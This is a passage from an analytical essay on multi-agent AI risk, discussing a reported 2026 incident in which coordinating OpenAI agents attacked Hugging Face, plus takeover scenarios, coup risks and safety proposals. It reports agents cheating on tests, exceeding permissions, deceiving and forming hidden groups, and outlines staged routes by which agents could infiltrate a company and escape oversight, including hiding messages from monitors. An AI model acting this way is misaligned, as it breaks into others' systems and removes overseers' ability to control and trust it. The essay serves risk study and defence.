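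People who stress the system surrounding a model also have evidence that it can greatly change what the model does. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the standing instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. But these tests measured attacks, not whether agents look for each other, and agents might still do that under ChatGPT's instructions.

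### Civilizations, tribes and prompt loops

In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport objects to commentators who described the successive message boards as secret AI civilizations. He prefers to call the agents prompt loops. He argues that a model's written reasoning may have little to do with what produced its answer, and that a model trained on many stories about rogue AI will tend to write in their style. Newport therefore thinks it is misleading to quote selected remarks as evidence of a united, malicious mind.

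This is a good objection to some of the evidence. The claim that agents acted from altruism depends heavily on what they wrote about their motives, and "Sacrifice rational" is the sort of line a model might have picked up from fiction. The objection hardly weakens the evidence from the number of messages, the assignments and the founder's hand-over, which records what the agents did. A simple program can be part of a very effective organisation, and Newport himself calls the messages between unrelated agents the most unexpected part of the incident.

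Newport also expects long chains of automatic prompts to drift into a garbled version of the original goal. One of his readers replies that the agents pursued a few technical goals intelligently and persistently. Both descriptions fit, since the agents worked coherently for days towards something they didn't need. Another reader defends describing the agents as having beliefs and goals because it leads to testable predictions. For example, the agents presumably would not have done much of what they did if they had not believed that the grading would check their methods.

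The psychologist Michael Morris goes further than the commentators Newport criticises. In *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, Morris (2026) argues that the agents behaved like a tribe, not a swarm. Members of a swarm react to their neighbours, as birds in a flock do, while members of a tribe share norms, make sacrifices for the group and maintain institutions that outlast them. Morris thinks the agents developed these tribal traits in the same order as our ancestors did, but much faster.

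The inboxes, sacrifices and hand-over look more like a tribe than a flock, but it is doubtful that they developed in that order. The founder handed over its work on the same morning as some of the first risky experiments, before the inboxes caught on. The speed is also less remarkable than it seems, because the agents' model had learned from a huge written record of people using rules about ownership and vetoes, which our ancestors had to invent. The agents needed only to recognise that such rules would be useful, and they could expect other copies to understand them at once.

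### Comparisons that would separate the readings

The incident changed several things together. It involved a new model, training in collaboration, large budgets, impossible tasks and a means of communication. To find out which mattered most, someone would have to vary them one at a time, with the same number of agents and the same total budget. The three main readings predict different results:

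| Comparison with the original group | If the model's ability matters most | If contact matters most | If training in collaboration matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, no contact | Achieves about as much | Achieves much less | Achieves much less |
| Weaker model with the same training, in contact | Achieves much less | Achieves nearly as much | Achieves nearly as much |
| Equally able model without the training, in contact | Achieves about as much | Achieves about as much | Cooperates little and achieves less |

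The answer would probably be a mixture of intelligence and coordination, and the proportions would matter. For instance, a weaker model might coordinate just as well but still fail at the hardest steps. Those who stress intelligence would then be right about this attack, but weaker models would already be able to coordinate.

OpenAI has withdrawn the research model even from its own researchers, so an exact repeat is unlikely, but it could still use the transcripts it has. It gave some tasks to several agents, and most of the tens of thousands it launched never joined the board. OpenAI could therefore compare agents that found the board with agents that didn't but had the same model, task and budget. This would give a rough estimate of how much contact through the board added. The estimate would probably be too high, because the agents that found the board may already have been more persistent.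 Comparing agents that found it early with those that found it late would remove some of that bias.

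## What a superhuman-coordination scenario would look like

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and most of their projects lasted only days. To take control of anything important, a group of AIs would need an aim that outlasts its members' tasks, and would have to keep pursuing it for months or years while people replaced the models and reorganised the work.

In this scenario, each AI is about as able as a good engineer, lawyer or campaign manager, but together the AIs coordinate better than any human organisation. Their advantages would be size, speed and reliability. Large human conspiracies tend to fail because members quarrel, boast, retire or develop scruples. A conspiracy of 100,000 AIs that did none of these things would be extraordinary, even if no member was especially clever.

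Current agents fall well short of superhuman coordination. Anthropic finds that they work together efficiently when one can use another like a tool, sending it a clear request and getting a clear result back. They struggle when they must treat each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. A hidden group would consist largely of such peers unless it set up a chain of command.

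### Cotra's forecast

In August 2026 Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, described how a group like this could end up in control, giving her own view and not METR's. In her scenario, agents form a lasting unauthorised group inside an AI company and bring newer models into it. The company hands more and more of its work to AIs, until the group controls what the company does and how it builds future systems. By then governments and armed forces may also depend on those systems, which would allow the group to take power.

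Cotra thought that frontier agents would probably be capable of the first stage, setting up the group, within six months, by about the end of February 2027. She did not predict a takeover by then, and she added an explanation on August 30 after readers asked what she meant. Her six-month estimate covers what agents could do, not whether they would try. She thought they might try hard to keep such a group going after another jump like the one she had just seen in the scale of their cooperation, the ambition of their aims and their willingness to deceive, but she gave no date for that jump.

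She also wrote that the incident felt more than halfway to a takeover, starting from the cheating that was publicly known six months earlier. That cheating typically involved a single agent editing a test or opening an answer file. Her Comparison is an impression of severity, not a probability, and nobody has a scale for measuring the remaining distance. That distance includes holding on to power against governments, which may be much harder than anything agents have done so far.

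### A group that lasts

A lasting group of AIs needs members that still share an aim after their tasks end, computing power it can use without anyone noticing, and a way for new members to find the group. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, calls this kind of activity insider infiltration. In October he classed it as hypothetical, though he thought it might happen soon, whereas AIs had already broken into other organisations' systems.

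The group could need only a small share of the company's computing power. If the company ran a million agents and the group controlled enough computing power to run one in a thousand of them, it would have a thousand agents working all 168 hours of the week. At human speed, they would do as many hours of work as 4,200 engineers on forty-hour weeks, or about 1,300 if coordination wasted 70% of the effort.

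It may become easier for AI agents to communicate with each other. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, discusses the discovery of another OpenAI message board and expects more capable agents to create their own channels increasingly often. He worries that these channels will also make it easier for agents to develop their own aims.

But size makes a group easier to find. Suppose each member has a 0.1% chance every month of giving the group away. A group of ten would have a 94% chance of staying hidden for six months, while a group of a thousand would have about a 0.25% chance. This assumes that members slip up independently and that someone notices the slips and understands them. OpenAI didn't understand the message board it erased in July, so even a large group may go unnoticed by people who aren't looking for one.

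The simplest protection is that the agents may not want to form a lasting group. Cotra notes that the agents in July made little effort to hide from people or plan for the long term. A company could also account for its computing power closely enough to notice a thousand agents it hadn't launched.

### Newer models join

AI companies replace their models often, so a group of only one model would not last long. In Cotra's account, the group recruits newer and more capable models and tries to make sure they share its interests. For this to work, the new models would have to come across the group and side with it, or the group would have to influence their training.

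The group would then face the same problem as the company. If developers can't reliably give a new model the aims they intend, agents of ordinary ability can't be sure of doing so either. A cleverer model with other aims might report the group, ignore it or take it over. It would help the agents that companies train successive models by similar methods, so a new model may already share an old one's habits. Still, if each handover had an 80% chance of success, the group would survive five of them about a third of the time.

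At this step, the scenario also stops being purely about coordination, because the more capable models that join give the group abilities it didn't begin with. This fits Bostrom's claim that one form of superintelligence could in time produce the others. People who fear intelligence and people who fear coordination can therefore both cite Cotra's sequence, since coordination starts the process and greater intelligence may be needed to finish it. Karnofsky's argument about hundreds of millions of copies is a purer case of coordination because it never requires the copies to become more intelligent.

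### The company comes to depend on it

The group could gain control of the company just by doing enough of the company's work, including building and securing later AIs, while people were unable to check what the group did.

Suppose a company has 5,000 employees and a million agents. Even if the employees spent their entire eight-hour day reviewing the agents' work, each would have 200 agents to review and about two and a half minutes for each one. The company would have to use AIs to check the agents. Drexler's argument implies that this would add little safety if the checkers were copies of the agents.

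Testing agents one at a time might not reveal whether people could still correct the group. Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents can each accept correction or shutdown and still form a group that doesn't.

The company could slow this process by having people keep doing some of the essential work, or by using another developer's models to do the checking. Both would take time and money while rivals pressed ahead. The group would have to keep the company's products working, because the company would investigate if they stopped. The more of the company the group ran, the more of its effort would go into running the company well.

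### Governments, and then control

Governments would have to depend on systems from the same company, or from several companies whose agents cooperated, for work they couldn't suspend. A tax office doesn't depend on new software in this sense if it can go back to its old software when the new software works badly. Armed forces often keep old equipment for decades and buy from more than one supplier, so this stage could take a long time unless fear of a foreign rival made them move faster.

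Cotra is least specific about the final stage. She writes that full dependence could make it possible to seize hard power, meaning the power to compel people by force, but doesn't explain how. The group might need less force than one would expect. *AI-Enabled Coups*, from the research organisation Forethought, points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening. AIs that controlled a fraction of a country's autonomous weapons might be in a similar position.

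The group would also have to keep what it took. It would need power stations, chip factories and the people who run both, until robots could replace them. If it seized a capital and then lost its electricity supply, people could probably take back control.

The likelihood of this scenario depends heavily on whether later safeguards could still work after earlier ones had failed. The five stages are connected, since a company that fails to notice the group early will probably fail to notice it later. As a made-up example, if each stage had an even chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have a chance of about 3%. If the first stage had an even chance and each later one had an 80% chance, the total would be about 20%.

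### Why a group's aims might grow

All of this assumes that the group has a goal that requires power. Anderson gives three reasons why a group of agents may develop more ambitious goals than its members have: formation, drift and selection. He loosely credits the core of the argument to Hu and Mallen's August 2026 post *AI swarms are starting to pose indirect takeover risk*.

Formation is about which agents look for partners. An agent with an ambitious aim needs more computing power, skill and permissions than it has, so it has more reason to recruit others. The July case partly fits this, because the agents sought each other out mainly after getting stuck, but they were stuck on impossible tasks rather than ambitious ones. Anderson expects this to change as agents become more capable, because they will be able to achieve modest aims alone.

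Drift happens inside the group when members occasionally acquire new aims. The more ambitious aims may spread furthest, because the agents that hold them try hardest to gain influence. Anderson calls this more speculative, and the incident is some evidence against it, since the agents kept to their modest goal.

How agents describe themselves might also change how they behave. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* suggests that agents that see themselves as a swarm may accept tasks that don't help them, imitate their neighbours and put the group's interests first. They might even take on the destructiveness that people associate with swarms. This could make members more loyal to whatever aim the group has, but not necessarily make that aim more ambitious. Anderson also cites Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model alone.

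Selection can increase the share of secretive groups even if no group changes its behaviour, because secretive groups are more likely to survive. Suppose 90 groups operate openly and 10 are secretive, and each clean-up by the company removes 90% of the open groups but only 30% of the secretive ones. After two clean-ups, about one open group and five secretive ones remain, so the secretive share has risen from a tenth to more than four-fifths.

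Anderson infers that the surviving groups would be more persistent and therefore more ambitious. The step from persistence to ambition is doubtful, because a group can pursue something trivial in secret for a long time. Selection could also work through training if accounts of these incidents ended up in the data for later models, but Anderson doesn't expect a large effect from one incident.

He says the incident is mixed evidence for the overall claim, and he expects the three mechanisms to strengthen as agents become more capable. That is plausible for formation. To test this for drift and selection, researchers would need to follow many groups over time, and so far they have closely studied only a few.

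### Would people see it coming?

Matthew Barnett, who has criticised Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that the ability to coordinate is a matter of degree, so AIs will improve at it little by little, some faster than others. He expects power to concentrate gradually in groups of AIs, so that people would notice the harm before it became extreme and could pull back if it was too great. He also doubts that copies of an AI would unite automatically, because developers adapt them to different uses and each copy might care about its own situation.

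He adds that AIs strong enough to win might still prefer not to fight. Wars are wasteful and risky, and AIs could become very rich by trading and obeying the law instead. They would also gain little by defeating people too weak to threaten them. Barnett put the chance of a catastrophic takeover in the next 50 years at maybe 10%.

One commenter replied that people would remain an indirect threat as long as they could build new AIs with different goals. Another thought that AIs might have to act quickly if people were making rapid progress in controlling AI, because any advantage the AIs had might be temporary.

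Barnett wrote this well before 2026, so that summer's incidents are a reasonable test of his prediction. They support him in one respect, since agents showed a worrying ability to cooperate while the damage was still limited. But the warning was slow to reach the public. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and that the company did not start to explain until the end of July.

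It's less clear that people will pull back. OpenAI withdrew the research model, and Platformer reports a new debate about whether lawmakers should do more to slow frontier development. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* assessed several of the incidents using a method for spotting early signs of lost control, and concluded that they deserve sustained attention. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* argues that the Hugging Face attack still hasn't received enough attention. One of Barnett's commenters had anticipated this, noting that people noticed climate change long ago and still struggle to agree on what to do. Cotra doubts that the next warning will be as clear, because a later group could hide better and companies could play down what they find.

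### Sudden turns

Anderson's work suggests another reply to Barnett, which is that many agents can change their behaviour at once even if their ability to coordinate has grown slowly. Anderson is concerned with agents that behave well in most situations and badly in a particular one, rather than with the classic worry of an AI that carries a hidden aim from task to task and waits for its chance. If the agents share a model, a situation that triggers bad behaviour in one may trigger it in the rest.

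He describes two ways this could happen. Bad ideas could spread from agent to agent, as the plan to attack Hugging Face did within hours. Or many agents could encounter the same trigger in a shared environment, such as a company's codebase. In that case, they wouldn't need to communicate.

A warning system that looked for hidden aims would miss a sudden turn of this kind, because there would be none to find beforehand. The turn would also be clumsier than a plot, because agents that all start misbehaving at once haven't agreed on who does what, and a sudden impulse wouldn't give them the patience that Cotra's sequence requires. Anderson accepts that correlated failures are less dangerous than coordinated scheming but thinks AI companies underestimate them. He also cites an experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues, who found that the spread of bad behaviour between agents is currently easy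 to reduce.

The two processes could combine. Developers are training agents to work together because customers want them to, so growing coordination would mostly look like a better product. If the agents' aims then changed suddenly, they would already have the habits and tools of a large organisation. Even if Barnett is right that coordination improves gradually, people could have very little warning of the change that made it dangerous.

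### Compared with a single superintelligence

| | A group of AIs, each as able as a skilled person | A single superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| When danger begins | When many AIs do important work that people can't check, possibly before any of them is superhuman | When one system can outplan its opponents, possibly after a jump in ability that nobody notices |
| How visible it is | Messages and computing use leave traces, but each member may pass tests of individual ability | Tests may reveal its ability unless it hides it, but its planning leaves few messages to find |
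| What limits it | Hardware, access, the members' willingness to cooperate, and problems that none of them can solve | Hardware, access, and the time that experiments take |
| Whether people could survive a partial failure | Probably, if they don't yet depend on the group and can stop it re-forming | Probably, if it acts too early, but it would be better at judging when to act |

The last row matters most for judging how much people can learn by trial and error. The Hugging Face attack was a partial failure of the first kind, and everyone survived it, so people can learn from it. MIRI expects that people would get no such chance to learn from a failure involving a superintelligence.

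A group may be easier to damage than to eliminate, though. A human organisation that lost 90% of its staff might need years to recover, while a group of 100,000 agents that lost 90% would still have 10,000, each able to brief new copies. New groups could also form, as they did at OpenAI. People would therefore have to remove the groups they discovered and also change whatever made the agents form them.

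### When people give the orders

A large group of AIs is easier to assemble if a person supplies the aim. Forethought expects that the leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials would be the likeliest to stage an AI-enabled coup, and thinks it could happen even in an established democracy. It identifies three main risks:

- institutional leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to them alone;
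- AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect;
- a few people could gain exclusive access to the abilities that a coup requires.

Anyone who seizes power today needs the help of many soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. A loyal AI workforce could replace them. Forethought's analysis concerns AIs that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, so the risk it describes depends on capability as well as coordination. But loyalty would matter even in AIs of ordinary ability, since 10,000 competent and obedient AIs could replace 10,000 reluctant clerks.

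Exclusive access would make the other two dangers worse. Forethought notes that it could also strengthen more traditional methods by giving a leader far more help with political strategy, propaganda and finding weaknesses in a constitution. The plan would be much harder if rivals, courts and legislatures had equally good AI, if the AIs refused unlawful orders, or if no small group could change the AIs' instructions alone.

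Guarding against this scenario can conflict with guarding against the one in which AIs act for themselves. An AI that always obeys its owner would not join a hidden group against the company, but it would be ideal for a coup. One that sometimes refuses is safer if its owner is malicious, provided that people can trust its reasons for refusing.

The agents may not need to be loyal. Anderson describes a hacking group known as GTG-1002 that used Anthropic's Claude in an espionage campaign and divided the work into parts that looked harmless. The agents didn't have to share the hackers' aim because none of them could see it. Sienicki and Sienicki's point about authority also applies to such a campaign, since the hackers had only the access they could steal, while a head of state would start with an army.

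Influence campaigns require even less ability. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2025), by Daniel Schroeder and colleagues, published in *Science* in January 2026, warns of groups of AI agents that join online communities and create a false appearance of agreement. According to UBC Computer Science's *Swarms of coordinated AI bots can flood online communities and threaten democracy* (2026), the agents' fake personas could adapt to people's responses in real time.

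If 300 residents regularly posted in a town's online group and an operator added 60 invented ones who agreed with each other, a sixth of the people who seemed to be giving the town's opinion would be fake. Earlier bots could be spotted because they repeated themselves, as some did on Moltbook, but language models can give each invented resident a different history and writing style. Schroeder and colleagues cite experiments in which most language models could write election falsehoods at low cost that seemed more human than text by real people.

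This version of the scenario depends least on intelligence, because it needs only ordinary writing ability and its effect comes from numbers and consistency. The evidence that it would work is incomplete. Convincing text doesn't necessarily change votes, and people who know that their online neighbours may be fake might become harder to influence. They might also stop trusting real neighbours, which would be a different kind of harm.

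Schroeder and colleagues propose several defences, summarised by Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute. Platforms would look continuously for statistically unusual coordination and use simulated swarms to test their defences before elections. Users could choose tools that flag probable swarm activity, and rules would require automated accounts to identify themselves. Because attackers will adapt, the researchers don't expect detection alone to be enough. Unlike a hidden group inside a company, an influence campaign has to act in public to have any effect, so investigators can study it without access to the operator's computers.

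## What each view implies for safety priorities

Governments and AI companies have to decide what to test, limit and pay for before anyone knows which view is right. The three views recommend different things:

| | If individual intelligence is the main driver | If coordination is the main driver | If the surrounding system is the main driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure | The hardest problems each new model can solve alone, and whether it hides its abilities | What groups of agents can do, how readily they cooperate, and how many run at once | What agents have access to, who depends on them, and how failures spread |
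| Where to set limits | Training, and research that makes training more efficient | Contact between agents, the size of groups, and training in teamwork | Permissions and authority, with penalties for agents and their owners |
| What to research first | How to give one very capable model the aims its developers intend | How cooperation starts and spreads, and how to keep failures independent | Identity, reputation, liability and recovery from failures |
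| What would be wasted if the view were wrong | Years of benefits from better models, while existing ones could still do great harm in large numbers | Much of the useful work that large groups do, while a single brilliant system would not need a group | Rules that a superintelligence or a united group could evade, though they would still reduce everyday harm |

A group of agents is harder to test than a single model, and institutions' dependence on agents is harder still to measure. A developer can test a single model before releasing it. To test a group, it has to run many copies for days, and the result may change with the number of copies, their instructions and the other models they interact with. Nobody can measure in a laboratory how much a hospital or a power grid will rely on agents, because that depends on what customers do after the release.

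The priorities also differ in how much would be lost if the view behind them were wrong. Research on alignment, which means giving a model the aims its developers intend, would rarely be wasted, because copies of a model share its aims. A long halt to training would be a very expensive mistake if the danger did not come mainly from general intelligence. Rules about access and liability would keep most of their value, since price-fixing and careless automation do harm even if AI never threatens humanity's survival.

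### Limits on training

People who fear a single superintelligence want capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. In AISI's tests, new models routinely completed a break-in that their predecessor never managed, which shows why someone has to test every new model. But a test can only reveal the abilities of an existing model, which may be too late if the model is dangerous as soon as training ends.

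Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would prefer to set limits by capability, but nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do. They therefore limit the computing power that goes into training. Their draft, written at MIRI, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China with these main restrictions:

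- no training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations;
- no more than 10²³ operations of further training for a model that already exists;
- approval and monitoring of any training run above 10²² operations, with American and Chinese inspectors on site;
- no cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside a monitored facility;
- no research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

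The first limit was already below the frontier when they wrote, since training DeepSeek-V3 had taken about three times as much computation. The limit on chips makes the limits on training enforceable. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform 10²² operations in around a week but would need about two years for 10²⁴, even at full speed.

The restriction on research is the most controversial part, and Scher and colleagues say they are not excited about it. They include it because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need permission. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, which would make the restriction easier to check.

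The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues accept that it would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, that it would require intrusive inspections, and that governments don't yet have the political will for it. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the halt.

Someone who thinks coordination is the main source of AI risk would find a large gap in the draft. It stops the training of better models but lets people keep using existing ones, with no limit on how many copies they run. Its definition of frontier methods also excludes anything that doesn't change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting, so developers could probably keep improving how agents work together.

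An uninspected cluster of 16 H100s could run about 160 human-level agents if each needs 10¹⁴ operations a second, as Karnofsky assumed. Five such clusters could run more agents than joined the attack on Hugging Face, although the draft counts clusters networked to work together as one.

Scher and colleagues acknowledged in November 2025 that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would take more invasive measures. If Cotra is right that agents will probably be able to set up a lasting hidden group by early 2027, a halt to training would no longer be enough.

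The agreement would still create much of what a limit on the number of agents requires. Each country would keep a register of its large clusters and update it every 90 days, and inspectors would check whether the chips were training models or running them. The inspectors could then count the running agents without a separate system. The coalition could also restrict training that teaches agents to work together, because training runs above 10²² operations could use only approved techniques.

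### Limits on groups

People who worry about coordination would test models in groups as well as alone. In Anthropic's experiment on pooling facts, for example, tests of single agents would have missed nearly all the difference between the models.

Tests of groups should also cover what agents are willing to do. A developer could place an agent among others that are doing something unauthorised and see whether it joins them, ignores them or tells a person. Varying the size and make-up of the group would show whether the agent's behaviour depends on the group, as it did for the Grok agents in *Emergence World*.

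If OpenAI is right that its agents' unauthorised cooperation grew out of training in authorised cooperation, developers also need to take care with training. They could reward agents for working together only through approved channels and for reporting any that don't. They would have to avoid making agents so wary that they withhold information their own group needs, as o3 did.

Limiting contact between agents would make it harder for them to recruit each other or pass work to later instances. It would not prevent every kind of coordination, since Anthropic's pricing agents matched each other's prices without any private channel. A company also loses much of the benefit of using many agents if the agents can't share what they find.

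Running agents on different models would make their failures less likely to coincide. Suppose each model has a 5% chance of a serious hidden flaw. If every agent runs the same model, there is a 5% chance that all are flawed. If the agents are divided among five models with independent flaws, the chance that all are flawed falls to about one in three million, but the chance that at least one model is flawed rises to about 23%.

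That trade-off is good if a catastrophe requires most agents to fail together, but bad if a single flawed model could cause one by itself, as people who fear a superintelligence expect. The two views therefore conflict, since one supports having many different models and the other supports having as few powerful models as possible. In practice, the models would also be less independent than assumed in the calculation, because developers use similar data and methods.

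The simplest proposal is to limit the number of agents. Davenport wants to outlaw large swarms, though he does not oppose agents in general and has co-written a book about them. He thinks a person must be able to follow what the agents do, which he considers possible with perhaps fewer than ten. He argues that even a group of people could not keep track of more. He cites a Google DeepMind paper that draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom's idea that shared governance depends above all on how easy monitoring is. Davenport would rely on people to do the monitoring, while the DeepMind researchers hope that agents will monitor each other but admit that nobody has worked out how.

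One objection to a limit of ten agents is that larger swarms do useful work. The limit would have ruled out Anthropic's 45-agent search for security flaws and the 10,000-agent solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which Davenport himself calls impressive. Davenport also reports that hackers already direct swarms to study targets and build malware. Criminals would be the least likely to obey a ban, so it could leave defenders with fewer agents than attackers.

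A ban would also need a definition of a swarm. OpenAI intended the agents on its cybersecurity test to work alone. A rule against deliberately organising large groups would therefore have permitted the test that led to the Hugging Face attack and forbidden the project that solved Navier–Stokes. A rule that counted every agent a company runs would have covered both, but would also apply to a company whose thousand customers each use one agent for unrelated tasks.

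A more workable limit would depend on what the agents can do and how well their operator can watch them. Ten thousand agents that can only write proofs for a computer to check need much less supervision than fifty that can send emails and spend money. This limit would be less simple than Davenport's rule, and regulators would have to judge each operator's monitoring, but it would keep his main point that nobody should run more agents than they can supervise.

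### Rules, identity and liability

People who blame the surrounding system would put less effort into perfecting agents or keeping them apart and more into the rules that govern them. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) argues that a group of safe agents is not automatically safe. It proposes supplementing existing training with a public set of rules that software enforces while the agents work.

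They call this a governance graph, a map of the statuses an agent can have, such as active, fined or suspended, and the behaviour that moves it between them. One program checks records of the agents' actions and messages against the rules, and a second imposes the penalties. Neither program needs information about how an agent reasons, so the same rules can apply to models from different companies.

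Pierucci and colleagues distinguish norms from rules. A norm is a standard for what an agent ought to do, while a rule also specifies the consequences of not doing it. On their account, training gives agents only norms, which they may abandon when a goal seems important enough. People often follow norms out of conscience or concern for their reputation. AIs may have no reliable equivalent, so the scheme depends on formal penalties.

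If an agent would gain u from an action and the penalty is S, it is left with u − S, so no agent benefits from breaking a rule when S is larger than the most that any agent could gain by breaking it. Suppose a pricing agent could earn an extra $100 a day by joining a cartel. A fine of $101 would be enough if the monitor always noticed, but the fine would have to exceed $500 if the monitor noticed on only one day in five.

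Setting the penalties is harder than it looks from the formula. In the simplest version, an agent is either active or suspended. Pierucci and colleagues point out that a small pricing anomaly might then bring the same suspension as systematic manipulation. Cautious agents might stop competing normally, while aggressive ones might carry on and accept an occasional suspension. More levels of penalty would be fairer but harder to understand and check.

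Penalties also deter only agents that have something to lose. Some of the agents at OpenAI ended their own runs to help the group, so the threat of suspension might not have stopped them. The monitor can miss violations too, since Pierucci and colleagues cite research in which agents hid messages inside harmless-looking output. The scheme therefore looks more promising for ordinary commercial agents than for a group determined to hide, and a superintelligence might evade the monitor altogether.

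It is also unclear whom to punish. If the penalty applies to one running process, its owner can start an identical copy with a clean record. If it applies to the model, thousands of agents that did nothing wrong are penalized too. The owner is usually the most sensible target, because a court can fine the owner and the owner can change the agent's instructions. This requires identification that links each agent to a person or company, which would also let owners build a reputation.

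Liability works less well when nobody in particular is at fault. For example, no owner is to blame if household agents overload the grid by all charging cars at the cheapest hour. A court might instead hold responsible the company that supplied the agents or the one that runs the network. Experts disagree about whether infrastructure providers should answer for multi-agent risks, and more data would not settle the dispute because it is about values, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). One expert surveyed for the paper thought these providers could require proof of identity for sensitive requests, since much of the agents' traffic passes through their services.

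Some failures can be prevented without penalties. Pierucci and colleagues think common standards can deal with much miscoordination, because agents that share a goal have no reason to ignore a standard that helps them reach it. For example, the two drivers who blocked an ambulance needed only to agree on which side to pull over to. Collusion and conflict are harder to prevent because the agents involved may benefit from them.

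Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents deal with each other in sandbox economies, which are markets wholly or partly separated from the real economy. Operators would record transactions, track reputations and oversee the market, giving them a chance to discover a cartel or a chain of failures before it did much damage. As with limits on contact, stricter separation would make the agents safer but less useful.

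### Has the field neglected groups?

After the Hugging Face attack, some critics said AI safety research had concentrated on single systems and treated groups of them as a secondary problem, despite years of warnings. Drexler wrote at length about systems of many AIs in 2019, and Hammond, Tomašev, Kulveit and their colleagues all described multi-agent dangers in 2025. OpenAI shut down one message board but did not then monitor properly for others. The critics said that even after the attack, people discussed the risk of catastrophe mainly in terms of what a single model might do.

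If this is right, the neglect has practical consequences, because researchers had already proposed remedies, including testing groups of agents, monitoring them for collusion, giving them ways to report misbehaviour, and training them in social norms.

The best reply is that safety work on single models often makes groups safer too. Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran the same model, and if it had reliably refused to break into another company's systems, the attack would hardly have happened, however many copies found the message board. A researcher with limited time could therefore reasonably start with the model. People who expect a superintelligence soon can add that today's groups of agents may matter little once it arrives.

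This reply is weaker when agents behave differently around other agents. Testing an agent alone might not reveal that it would take an unauthorised step if another agent told it to go ahead, as happened at OpenAI. The reply fails completely when each agent serves its owner well and the harm comes from the agents' combined effect. The criticism therefore seems fair when applied to testing and monitoring. It is less fair when applied to catastrophic risk, since Cotra, Anderson, and Hu and Mallen all wrote about how groups of agents could lead to a takeover within weeks or months of the attack.

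Expert opinion before the attack gives some support to both sides. From September to November 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to assess 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. The experts judged the five most severe risks to be dangerous capabilities, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, centralisation of power, and false information. Multi-agent risks were not among these five, or among the five that experts most often named as a top concern.

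The experts still took multi-agent risks seriously. On average, they gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something such as democracy. Saeri and colleagues warn that risk specialists may give higher estimates than people with a record of accurate forecasting.

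The ranking favours the intelligence view less clearly than it might seem to. The risk of AI systems pursuing their own goals against people's wishes was also missing from both lists of five. Dangerous capabilities were on both, but so was the centralisation of power, which fits better with the view that the surrounding system matters most.

The categories also overlap. An expert who worried about a swarm carrying out cyberattacks could have counted that risk under cyberattacks instead of multi-agent risks. One participant described multi-agent systems as "more a catalyst of other risks" than a separate risk. Another was less worried about a first AGI suddenly emerging than about many systems coordinating faster than people could intervene. A low rank for multi-agent risks is therefore weak evidence that coordination matters little.

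Multi-agent risk was not an obscure subject either. Of the 272 experts, 109 said they had expertise in it, compared with 84 for weapons and cyberattacks. But they assessed their own expertise, and people can have opinions about groups of agents without having tested them. All the experts gave their final answers before the incidents of 2026, which might have changed the ranking.

### Measures that all the views support

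Some precautions would help whichever view is right. People who fear a superintelligence would not expect these precautions to contain one, but could still value them for catching weaker systems and gaining time.

Companies should know how many agents they are running and who started each one. A developer that compared its computing use with the jobs its staff had approved could notice a hidden group of agents or a single model running extra copies of itself. The same records would help investigators trace harm to an owner. Companies routinely track money this way, and tracking agents would restrict very little legitimate work.

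Each agent should have only the access its task requires. A clever system would then have to work harder to get any access it lacked, a large group of agents would have fewer mistakes to exploit, and an accidental error would do less damage. But agents would ask people for permission more often, and people who receive too many requests tend to approve them without reading them.

The agents' work also needs checking by someone or something that doesn't share their weaknesses. A different company's model is less likely to have the same hidden aim, join the same group or make the same mistake. People should check a sample too, because models from different companies can still share flaws. Even with these checks, a checker may not understand work by a much more intelligent system.

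Agents and employees both need a way to report problems, which some agents on OpenAI's message board thought they lacked. A reporting channel would take little to set up, and one honest report might have been enough to alert the company. Scher and colleagues include protections for human whistleblowers in their agreement because an employee may notice a violation that inspectors miss.

Organisations that rely on agents should be able to work without them. A hospital or tax office could regularly practise switching its agents off, as many already practise for fires and power cuts. The exercise would show whether an organisation with the legal right to shut a system down could still do so in practice. It would help prepare for a misbehaving model, a hidden group of agents or an ordinary software failure.

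These precautions take time or money, so companies may not keep them up voluntarily. A developer that slows down to be careful bears the whole burden but shares the benefit with everyone, including its rivals. Countries face the same problem, because strict rules at home don't protect anyone from agents that run abroad. The experts in the Delphi study considered AI developers and governments most responsible for dealing with the risks, and users and the public most exposed to them. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, concludes that AI needs stronger safeguards, enforced rules and, for some risks, international coordination.
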